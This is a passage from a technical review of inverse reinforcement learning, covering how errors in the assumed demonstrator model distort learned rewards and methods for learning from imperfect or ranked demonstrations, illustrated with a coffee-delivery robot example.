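### How much error each model tolerates

| Assumed model | The learned reward has the right best policies if | The learned reward ranks all policies correctly if |
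|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The person takes all the best actions and no others | Not guaranteed, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes the best actions most often in every state | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | The person maximises causal entropy, with any α |

Under the optimality model, the learner treats every action it observes as a best action, with no allowance for error. If the demonstrator sometimes takes a worse action, the learned reward makes that action optimal too.

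The Boltzmann model is much more forgiving. The learned reward has the right best policies exactly when g gives every action some chance and, for every possible reward and in every state,

the likeliest actions under g(R) = the actions with the highest Q⋆(s, a)

Apart from that, the demonstrator can make mistakes at any frequency. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work even if the demonstrator never takes some of the actions.

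In the coffee example, a person who slips now and then still takes the dry path 88% of the time, so the robot learns the right choice. The person with the false belief usually takes the path that is worse for them, so the robot learns the wrong choice. It also learns the wrong choice from someone whose joystick can't produce the dry path.

Getting the whole ranking right is much harder. Suppose a person with w = 3 can take path B (worth −2), path A (worth −4) or path C (worth −7). They take B 60% of the time, A 15% and C 25%, perhaps because C is their usual way to their desk. A learner that assumes β = 1 and can give each path its own reward infers that A is 1.39 worse than B but C is only 0.88 worse. The robot correctly takes B while that path is open. If someone blocks B, the robot takes C and spills twice as much coffee as it would have on A.

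A wrong β preserves the ranking in other environments only if the learner can rescale the whole reward, because the error then only multiplies the reward by a positive number. In the coffee example, the learner can't do this because the weight on time is fixed at 1. If the person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner infers w = 5 when the true value is 3. This makes no difference in the original building. But in a building where the dry path takes 5 units of time, the person would prefer the short path (−4 against −5), and the robot would take the dry one (−5 against −6).

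The Boltzmann and entropy models can also predict different choices for the same rewards. Suppose one door leads to a single option worth 1.5 and another leads to three options worth 1 each. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person usually picks the single option. A person who fits the entropy model with α = 1 values the second door at 1 + log 3, or about 2.1, and picks it 65% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude from this person's choices that the second door leads to a higher reward.

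### A slightly wrong discount

None of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function. Skalse and Abate found the discount result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out afterwards which one a person used.

Suppose Anna can collect 1 point now or take a detour that earns nothing. Ben has the same choice, but on his detour he loses 95 points and gains 100 one step later. Both discount future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so Ben values his detour at −95 + 0.95 × 100 = 0, and the two behave identically despite their different rewards.

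A learner that assumes a discount of 0.99 must therefore infer the same reward for both. But at 0.99 Ben's deposit is worth 4, so his best policy is to take the detour, while Anna's is to collect the point. Any reward the learner infers will be wrong for one of them.

Correcting the robot's discount factor after learning doesn't help, because potential shaping that cancels out at the discount factor used for learning no longer cancels out at the correct one.

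The damage from assuming the wrong discount depends on how people use the learned reward. Suppose the robot stays in the same environment and plans with the wrong discount that the learner assumed. If the learned reward fits the behaviour exactly, the two errors cancel, and the robot takes the actions the person takes most often. That is fine if the person's discount reflects what they want, but if their impatience is a bias, the robot copies it. The errors stop cancelling when the robot moves to a new environment.

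Errors in the learner's model of the transition function cause the same difficulty. Suppose a learner believes that an action leads to each of two rooms with a 50% chance, when the chances are really 51% for the first room and 49% for the second. If the learner infers that the action is worth 1 on average, the rooms could be worth 1 each, or −99 and 101. With the correct probabilities, the action is worth 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

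### Does a small error at least stay small?

In 2023 Skalse and Abate required the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true reward, or to rank all policies exactly the same way. They presumed that a nearly correct discount would still give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* answers it using STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order.

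If actions affect what happens next, then any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance less than 0.5 of the true one. The same holds for any error in the transition function. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 would be little better than picking a reward at random.

The figure of 0.5 comes from cases like Anna and Ben's. Two true rewards can produce the same behaviour and still be a distance of 1 apart under the learner's discount, so any single learned reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

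These are worst cases, and they become more extreme as the error in the discount shrinks. Ben's detour looks better than the point only if the difference between the discounts times the amount he gets back is more than 1. With discounts of 0.95 and 0.99, any repayment above 25 is enough. If the discounts differ by 0.001, he must get back more than 1,000, even though all his visible behaviour depends on a single point. People do face such choices, for example when they lend money, but probably few of the tasks they demonstrate to robots include them.

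A designer could try to exclude these cases by restricting the rewards the learner considers. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are best, so assuming the wrong discount does no harm. The restriction helps only if the person's true reward satisfies it.

The distance also describes exactly which errors the Boltzmann and entropy models do tolerate. The person may be slightly wrong about what they want, but must pursue it in just the way the model assumes. More precisely, the learned reward stays within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. According to the longer 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate, with shaping, redistribution and scale set aside, that nearby reward may differ from the true one by a fraction sin(2 arcsin ε) of its length, or about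 20% for ε = 0.1.

### When the model predicts almost the right behaviour

The errors discussed so far are in a particular assumption, such as the discount. A small error can also be defined as one where the model's predictions are always close to the person's real behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to all such errors only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies.

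No continuous model satisfies this condition, and both the Boltzmann and entropy models are continuous. The proof uses people who are almost indifferent between two options. Someone with β = 1 who prefers path B to path A by 0.01 takes B 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, and the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is then 1, the maximum.

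This mistake does little harm, because the person loses only 0.01 each time the robot gets the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the longer paper that the proof shows a problem only for rewards close to zero, which are probably rare.

Requiring every reward to have a minimum size doesn't fully remove the problem, because a large reward can still barely affect behaviour. Ben's deposit, for example, involves large numbers that cancel out in his decisions. A designer would have to set a minimum for the part of the reward that affects the person's choices.

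### The same question with a few unknown numbers

Hong and colleagues start from a more limited problem, in which a short list of parameters θ determines the reward. The learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under its assumed model of the demonstrator. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters. They assume that the demonstrations would identify the true parameters uniquely if the model were correct, which sets reward ambiguity aside.

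They measure the error in the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a given state it is

D(true ‖ assumed) = Σ π_true(a) × log( π_true(a) / π_assumed(a) ), summing over all actions a

The divergence is zero when the model gives the correct probabilities, and it is large when the person often does things to which the model gives a very low probability. The divergence is 1.01 for the person who believes that the dry path takes 5 units of time. It is 0.00055 for someone who believes the path takes 2.1 units when it really takes 2.

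A small error in the model of the demonstrator can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a person whose divergence from the assumed model is arbitrarily small in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. Unrepresentative demonstrations don't explain this error, because each demonstrated action is the one the person is most likely to take in that state.

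In one of their examples, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers small numbers when θ is close to 0 and large ones when θ is close to 1. The learner sees one demonstration, the number 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But when θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around 1 than the model predicts. The true θ is about 0, so the learner's error is about as large as possible.

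The quirk barely affects the divergence because the interval can be extremely narrow. If it is a trillionth wide, the person chooses a number inside it less than once in a thousand tries, even though the demonstrated number is their most likely single choice. The construction also places the quirk exactly where the demonstration falls. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a human bias that would behave this way.

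### When a better model does give a better reward

Their positive result needs an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. The expected error in the reward then satisfies

E[ ‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ D(true ‖ assumed) ]

The expectation on the left is over the demonstrations the person might give. The one on the right is over the states the person visits, so errors in states the person never reaches don't count.

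Under the assumed model, the learned parameters fit the demonstrations at least as well as the true ones do. On average, the true parameters fall short of a perfect fit by exactly the divergence, so the learned ones can't fit better by more than that. If the curve of fit against parameters bends enough, two sets of parameters that fit almost equally well must be close together.

In the coffee example, suppose w lies between 0 and 5 and β = 1. Then c is about 0.018 and 2/c is about 113. For the person who believes the dry path takes 2.1 units of time, the bound limits the error in w to 0.25, and the actual error is 0.1. For the person who believes it takes 5 units, the actual error is 3, and the bound of 10.7 is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of w.

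The constant is so large because c depends on how much people's choices vary. Someone with w = 5 takes the dry path 98% of the time, and increasing w further would hardly change that. When people act very consistently, the curve is nearly flat and the bound is weak.

Strong log-concavity also fails in some simple tasks. It requires that once increasing a parameter makes an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is best when the parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

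### What the bound means for a wrong discount

For a person who discounts by γ_true when the learner assumes γ_assumed, Hong and colleagues prove that the expected divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ_assumed − γ_true| / ( (1 − γ_assumed) × (1 − γ_true) )

where R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, for a single step. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount of 0.99 and a true discount of 0.95, this is

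2 × 4 × 1 × 0.04 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 640

The bound of 640 on the divergence is too large to be reassuring. With rewards between −1 and 1, the assumed model gives every action enough probability that the divergence can't exceed about 201, however differently the person behaves. The learner also still has to multiply the bound by 2/c to limit the error in the reward.

The two discounts would have to agree to within about 0.000001 to bring the bound on the divergence down to 0.1 near a discount of 0.99. The bound is much smaller for people who don't look far ahead. It is about 1.5 for discounts of 0.5 and 0.45.

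A similar bound applies to people with false beliefs about the transition function. It uses the sum of the errors in the probabilities instead of the difference in discounts. With 4 actions and a discount of 0.99, shifting one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another gives a bound of 1,600. The formulas show that the divergence must shrink to zero as the error does, but they don't show that it is small for errors of a realistic size.

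### Tests with simulated and real people

So Hong and colleagues also measured the errors directly. They used three 8 × 4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. They gave the learner everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated on a scale from 1 to 4.

Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal past the lava when the waypoint was the better choice. Others discounted future rewards too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The researchers increased each bias gradually and calculated the results exactly, without sampling demonstrations. In all three grids, the error in the reward was small when the divergence was small. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour more in some grids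 than in others.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed the craft sideways, and others were still learning to fly. The researchers repeated each test with 10 separate samples of 10,000 observations.

To study real human behaviour, the researchers collected flights from 10 people playing a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to copy all ten players and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then tested assumed models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to an exact copy of this policy, with mixtures of the two in between. As the share of human behaviour in the model increased, both the divergence and the error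 in the reward fell.

This supports the idea that better models help, but the test was easy. Every step moved the model straight towards the correct answer, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias in a model may leave another in place or make it worse. Combining ten players into one policy also hides the differences between them. The learner had to find only one number, the position of the pad, so no other unknown parameter could absorb the error.

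### Why the two groups disagree

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Any reward function, or a large set of them | A few parameters with bounded rewards |
| Reward ambiguity | Included | Assumed away |
| Condition on behaviour | Few or none | Strong log-concavity, for the positive result |
| Demonstrations | Unlimited | A sample, with the error averaged over samples |
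| Error in the reward | How differently the two rewards rank policies | Squared distance between parameters |
| What the result must cover | Every possible true reward | The person's actual reward |

Much of the disagreement comes from reward ambiguity. Ben's deposit can mislead the learner because the learner has no independent information about the rewards for deposits and repayments. If the designer already knows every reward except the value of the goal, the learner can't be misled in this way. The optimistic results therefore apply best to tasks where the designer has already specified most of the reward, but people turn to IRL largely because they can't specify it.

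Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of error measure. For the person who prefers path B by 0.01, reversing the preference changes the parameter by only 0.02, because little reward is at stake. The STARC distance is still the maximum, because the robot would make the wrong choice every time.

Skalse and Abate argue that parameter distance is misleading and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist. They do not use lost reward because a robot may later work in an environment that magnifies any small disagreement, so they cannot bound the loss without knowing that environment.

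The objections are fair, but they don't invalidate the experiments, in which ordinary biases caused errors in proportion to how much they changed behaviour. The experiments don't refute the theorems either, because none of them gave the learner a reward function flexible enough to be badly wrong. Schwarzer and colleagues cite both groups as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle". That description fits Hong and colleagues' negative theorem but not their experiments or conclusion.

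### A bound for imperfect demonstrators in new environments

In 2026 Villin and colleagues proved a result that lies between these positions. It allows for ambiguity and measures lost reward across several environments, but it limits how the person may depart from the model. A single reward close to the true one must explain the person's behaviour in every environment. Up to a constant factor, the robot's loss in each training environment is then at most

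error from limited demonstrations + the demonstrator's own worst loss

More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. The robot can therefore do about as well as its teacher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it will do better. In an environment outside the training set, any remaining reward ambiguity adds to the loss.

The condition excludes many ordinary mistakes. Someone who thinks the dry path in one building takes 2.1 units of time acts there as if w were 2.9. In a building they know well, they act on their true weight of 3. No single w explains their choices in both buildings, even though the mistake is small.

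Villin and colleagues also find that a wrong confidence parameter β causes some loss, with a bound that grows with the square of the relative error. Their result differs from the finding that a wrong β is harmless because their robot follows the entropy model itself instead of simply taking the best action. The scale of the reward therefore affects how randomly the robot acts, and their measure of loss counts that randomness.

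The theorem covers only small departures from the model. For a task of 10 steps, with features of length at most 1 and a confidence parameter of 1, the weights of the nearby reward must be within 1/110 of the true weights in the directions that demonstrations can reveal. If the true weights have length 1 and demonstrations can reveal all of them, the theorem applies only when the confidence parameter is off by less than 1%. The paper's experiments used only simulated experts that fit the assumed model, so they don't show how close the bound is to the losses an imperfect demonstrator would cause.

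## Recovering a better reward from imperfect demonstrations

A guarantee that the robot will do about as well as its teacher is of little use when the teacher performs poorly. Datasets often mix people of different skill, and standard IRL treats their demonstrations as equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) shows that if everyone gives the same number of demonstrations, a maximum entropy policy fitted to all of them matches their average feature totals, so it earns exactly their average reward. Maximising the inferred reward can do better than following that policy, as it did for the simulated helicopter, but the helicopter's demonstrations contained only random errors. When people make systematic errors, the learner needs some other information about which demonstrations are better.

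### Ranking the demonstrations

The most direct information is a ranking from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to score states so that better trajectories get higher totals. If R(τ) is the total for trajectory τ, the network's probability that τ₂ is better than τ₁ is

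P(τ₂ is better) = exp(R(τ₂)) / ( exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) )

Training maximizes the probability of the given ranking, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward. The formula is the Boltzmann model with a choice set of two trajectories, so training doesn't require knowing what else the person could have done. To get enough training examples from a few demonstrations, T-REX compares thousands of short clips cut from them.

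In the coffee example, suppose a person's joystick allows only path A, which spills 1 unit of coffee, and path C, which spills 2. The person demonstrates each path once. A Bayesian learner that assumes the person could choose freely among A, B and C lowers the probability of w = 3 from 50% to 0.6%, and the robot takes path A. If the learner instead uses only the person's ranking of A above C, the probability rises from 50% to 60%. The robot then takes path B, the dry path, which is better than either path the person demonstrated.

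The main tests used eight Atari video games. A partly trained computer player supplied twelve demonstrations per game, which were ranked by their true scores. T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven games, though its scores are from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
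| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. In Q*bert, the policy learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in no demonstration. The learned reward for Q*bert matched the true one poorly, so a policy can far outperform its demonstrators without a correct reward.

With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX outperformed the best human in three of five games. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were ranked incorrectly. Online workers ranked 63% to 88% of the pairs of Atari demonstrations correctly, and with their rankings T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

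Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations in the order they were produced, assuming that a learner improves with practice. On most of the simulated robots, this worked about as well as the true ranking. The method might suit people who are getting used to a leader arm, but it would fail once they stopped improving or got tired.

### Using failed attempts

The simplest ranking has two levels, success and failure. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson changed maximum entropy IRL so that the policy matches the feature totals of successful attempts and avoids those of failed ones. Their method needs a success or failure label for every attempt and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Grollman and Billard showed in 2011 that a robot can learn from failures alone, but a person had to sort the failures into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that fell short.

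Failures are plentiful when a robot is hard to control, as in the hammering task with the Allegro hand. But a label for a whole attempt doesn't show which part went wrong. An operator may reach for the hammer perfectly and then drop it. If most failed attempts happened to start on the left side of the table, the learner could also assign a low reward to the left side.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

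*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which doesn't need people to rank demonstrations. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs it with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones and records the results. It assumes that more noise means worse performance, ranks the recordings by noise level and passes the ranking to T-REX. The learned reward is low for features that become more common as noise increases and high for those that disappear.

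D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 973 when the only demonstration had scored 188. It failed at Pong, scoring −9.5 when the best demonstration had scored 14. Its very high score in Q*bert came from a known loophole in the game.

Whether adding noise reveals what a person wants depends on the kind of mistake they make. In the coffee example, the person who only slips now and then chooses path A 12% of the time. Replacing all their actions with random ones raises this to 50%, so the noisier recordings contain more spills, and D-REX correctly learns that spills are bad. The person who wrongly believes that the dry path takes 5 units of time chooses path A 73% of the time. Fully random actions lower this to 50%, so the noisier recordings contain fewer spills, and D-REX learns that the dry path is worse.

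This person earns −3.46 on average, less than the −3 that random choices would earn, which breaks the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance. A designer might notice that in such a simple task. In a longer task, someone can do far better than chance overall but worse than chance on one feature, and the noise would then give that feature the wrong sign.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a different flaw in D-REX. It uses only the order of the noise levels. For any three recordings, its training objective puts the reward of the middle one halfway between the other two, whether the middle recording contained 50% noise or 1%. In ten simulated tasks, performance instead followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased. It was fairly flat at first, then fell steeply and levelled off, and the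 noise levels at which this happened differed between tasks.

Their method, SSRR, uses the curve in three steps:

1. An existing IRL algorithm infers a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. SSRR adds noise to the policy and scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward.
2. SSRR fits an S-shaped curve σ to these scores, which smooths out errors in the rough reward.
3. It trains a new reward so that each trajectory's total matches the curve at its noise level η, by minimising the average of ( R(τ) − σ(η) )².

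The table compares the two methods on three simulated robots. Correlation measures how closely the learned totals follow the true ones, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Robot | Correlation, D-REX | Correlation, SSRR | Return relative to demonstrations, D-REX | Return relative to demonstrations, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.94 | 149% | 263% |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.94 | 139% | 292% |
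| Ant | 0.62 | 0.97 | 189% | 341% |

The correlations are averages over five runs. To train the policies, the researchers picked the run whose reward best matched the true one, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They also taught a real seven-joint arm a topspin table tennis stroke by guiding it through five weak strokes. The arm succeeded 75% of the time, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones.

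SSRR still takes the direction of the curve from the rough reward, so if that reward treats a shared mistake as a goal, the curve will too. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), adds that the harm done by noise depends on whether it hits an important moment, and that random actions produce only some kinds of bad behaviour. Degrading the policy systematically, rather than with noise, gave rewards that matched the true ones at least as well. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) drops the assumption that noise always makes performance worse and estimates different levels of expertise within a mixed dataset.

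People's mistakes don't look much like random noise. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed demonstrations by 40 passers-by who used a game controller to make a robot arm pour toppings on ice cream. Exploring, making mistakes, pausing and nudging the arm back and forth took up about 48% of the recorded time, although 33 of the 40 completed the task. More than half of these episodes happened around the switch between parts of the task. If a policy trained to copy the demonstrations reproduces a regular pause beside the jar, added noise will break up the pause, and D-REX could learn a reward that favours pausing there.

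### Estimating each person's skill and bias

If several people have demonstrated a task, a learner can compare them. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, applies the entropy model to each person i, with reward weights w + bᵢ and confidence parameter βᵢ. Everyone shares the weights w, and bᵢ is person i's bias.

The algorithm adjusts all these numbers together to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. People with a higher βᵢ have more influence on w. If the model of a person earns more reward than their real demonstrations did, that person's βᵢ goes down. Each demonstration must be labeled with the person who gave it, but not with that person's skill.

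The data can't determine how to divide the weights between w and the biases, because adding any amount to w and subtracting it from every bᵢ leaves the predictions unchanged. The practical version of IRLEED therefore favours small biases, which makes w a kind of average of the weights people seem to have.

Suppose two people in an office judge the dry path correctly and a third believes it takes 5 units of time. With β fixed at 1, they appear to have w values of 3, 3 and 0. Choosing a common w to minimize the sum of the squared biases gives w = 2, and the robot takes the dry path. If all three believe the dry path takes 5 units, the common w is 0 and the robot spills the coffee. The Lunar Lander players had this kind of shared bias, since they all seemed to underestimate gravity.

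On small grids, IRLEED's policies did 30% better on average than those of maximum entropy IRL. The researchers generated the demonstrators from IRLEED's own model, with biases that averaged zero, so the method's main assumption was true by design. A test with Atari games was less favourable to IRLEED, because the data combined recordings of an expert computer player with recordings of people, made at a different frame rate and in different colours.

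| Training data | Space Invaders, standard IRL | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Q*bert, standard IRL | Q*bert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert computer player | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| People | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

The human recordings were nearly useless alone but helped IRLEED when it also had expert data. In a test with the hopping robot, IRLEED did worse with a mixture of poor and expert demonstrations than with the expert's demonstration alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the learned reward itself only on the grids, and they offer no guarantee that it is closer to the true reward than the one standard IRL learns.

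### Keeping every reward that fits

T-REX, SSRR and IRLEED each estimate a single reward. An alternative is to keep the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. For an optimal expert, these rewards are the solutions of Ng and Russell's inequalities.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, show that less skilled people can make this set much smaller. They assume that an optimal expert is available and that the learner knows a limit ξ on how much worse each other person does. A reward stays in the set only if

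V_expert(s) − V_other(s) ≤ ξ for every state s

where V is the expected return from that state onwards.

This helps with the driver who always takes the motorway, whose choices don't reveal whether the back road is slightly slower or flooded. Suppose each road has a reward between 0 and 1. The expert's choice shows only that the motorway's reward is at least as high, which leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. If a colleague always takes the back road and loses at most 0.1 in reward by doing so, the back road's reward is at most 0.1 lower. That leaves 9.5% of all possible pairs and rules out a flooded back road.

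The colleague's driving adds no information if it is identical to the expert's, or if ξ is so large that every reward satisfies the limit. Rare choices are also weak evidence, because someone who takes the back road one day in ten and loses at most 0.1 on average could be losing a full point each time. The learner also has to observe the extra people often enough to estimate their policies, and Poiani et al. prove that this can greatly increase the amount of data it needs. They leave practical algorithms to future research.

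Their example is motor racing, where a team can observe professionals, test drivers and new talent. Lap times show how much better one driver is than another. Few household tasks have a comparable measure, and it is hard to know how much reward a person loses without knowing what the reward is.

### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. The learner receives demonstrations from several imperfect people, along with a limit εₖ on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour. It keeps every reward under which each person's shortfall is within their limit. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set as long as no limit is lower than that person's actual shortfall.

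The paper describes behaviour by occupancy, the share of discounted time a person spends on each combination of state and action. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all these combinations. The paper proves two bounds on the gap, the most that the truly best policy could lose under any reward left in the set.

If some person, or some mixture of people, has occupancy d and limit ε, then

gap ≤ ‖d − d_best‖₁ + ε

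where ‖d − d_best‖₁ adds up the differences from the best policy's occupancy. Someone who spends 2% of the time on the wrong things differs by 0.04, so with ε = 0.01 the gap is at most 0.05. Because the rewards add up to 1, this says little about a reward spread thinly over thousands of states.

The more surprising theorem doesn't need anyone to be close to the best policy. It says that the gap is at most δ if the demonstrations can expose every seriously wrong reward. For each reward r under which the best policy would lose more than δ, there must be a person k and a reward r′ that makes the best policy optimal, such that

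- changing the reward from r′ to r helps the best policy more than it helps person k, and
- person k's loss under r′ is within δ of the limit εₖ, without exceeding it.

Under r, person k would then fall short by more than εₖ, so the learner can rule r out. A designer can't check either condition in advance because both involve the best policy, but they show that the limits must be nearly exact as well as true.

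Kim and colleagues also explain why weighting people by skill may not be enough. Methods that maximise likelihood, including maximum entropy IRL, tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often. Suppose one careful person always takes the dry path, eleven careless people always take the short one, and all give the same number of demonstrations. Even a learner that sets β = 5 for the careful person and β = 0.5 for the others infers that the short path is better, because the eleven together outweigh the one. With feasible sets, a limit of 0.05 for the careful person means the short path can be at most 0.05 better, however many careless people there are.

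In a similar constructed example, T-REX fails even though every comparison is correct. The comparisons only show other demonstrators beating the worst one, never the best compared with the mediocre ones. The mediocre option appears in more of the comparisons, so it gets all the reward. Adding one comparison between the best and a mediocre demonstrator would correct this example, so the failure comes from an incomplete ranking.

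The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single shortcut that no other demonstrator knew. The table shows how much the best policy would lose under the learned reward, so lower values are better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
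| One, who knows one shortcut | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, increasingly skilled | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, in the version with separate shortcuts | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, each with a separate shortcut | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last row is the best evidence for the approach, because all twenty people were poor demonstrators and the learner still recovered a nearly correct reward. The researchers then trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five tools correctly. The learned score was higher for the best response than for a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

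Even a correct feasible set isn't enough to choose a policy, because it always contains the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a clearly worse policy, such as random actions. When the limits εₖ are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring the result's performance, which requires some way to measure it.

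### When the robot can do better than its teachers

Brown, Goo and Niekum give a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrations. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, and the reward is never wrong by more than e in any state. The robot is certain to do better if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > D + 2e / (1 − γ)

where J is the true expected return and D is the largest difference between the robot's policy and the best policy in the expected total of any one feature. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2. If rewards are at most 1 per step, returns can reach 100, so demonstrators who fall short by more than 2 leave room for improvement, provided that D is small. At e = 0.5 the last term is 100, and the condition can't guarantee anything.

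Poor teachers make the left side of the condition larger, but they usually make the reward less accurate too. The condition also requires the robot to already behave much like the best policy, so it is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it.

The recordings alone don't contain the information needed to improve on the demonstrations. T-REX's formula depends only on the difference between two recordings' total predicted rewards, so reversing the whole ranking flips the sign of the learned reward, which then fits equally well. The same recordings can therefore support opposite goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, and other information is needed to show which end of the ranking is good.

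| Method | What someone has to supply | Where it might come from |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX | An order from worst to best | Scores, dates or human judges |
| Learning from failure | A label for each attempt | A check of whether the task got done |
| D-REX and SSRR | Confidence that random actions do worse | A trial run with random actions |
| IRLEED | Names, and confidence that biases differ | Records of who operated the robot, and their training |
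| Feasible sets | A limit on each person's loss | Lap times or test results |

These sources suit errors of execution, such as a slow lap or a dropped hammer. They are less useful when the measure leaves out part of what people want. Lap times, for example, rank drivers by speed but not by how the ride feels. A car that learned from such a ranking could extrapolate to driving faster than anyone in the data, even though most passengers in the driving studies wanted a car more cautious than themselves. A passenger who compares two whole rides can consider comfort as well as speed.

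## Asking people to compare behaviours as well as demonstrate

A person who can't steer a robot arm through a good pour can usually tell which of two pours was better. In a preference comparison, the robot produces both trajectories and the person only picks one, so a clumsy joystick doesn't limit what they can express. The learner also knows which options the person chose between. The person is judging the robot's actions, so their answer is about how the robot should behave. The driving studies suggest that people's own behaviour may not reveal this.

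The usual model of how people answer is the two-option Boltzmann formula that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations, with β added to represent how reliable the answers are. When asking for comparisons, though, the robot can also generate new trajectories and choose which ones to ask about.

Watching the outcome corrects some mistakes. Someone who believes the dry path takes 5 units of time will see the robot finish it in 2. But someone who wants to keep the robot away from the meeting room will still pick the short path, and a robot with no feature for the meeting room will still infer that this person hardly minds spills.

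The drawback is that each answer gives little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit, just enough to settle which of two equally likely rewards is right. A demonstration chosen from 1,024 possible trajectories could in principle carry ten bits. Most answers carry well under one bit. In the coffee example, asking a person with β = 1 to choose between paths A and B yields 0.21 bits on average, partly because even someone who minds spills a lot picks path A 12% of the time.

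### Behaviours that are too hard to demonstrate

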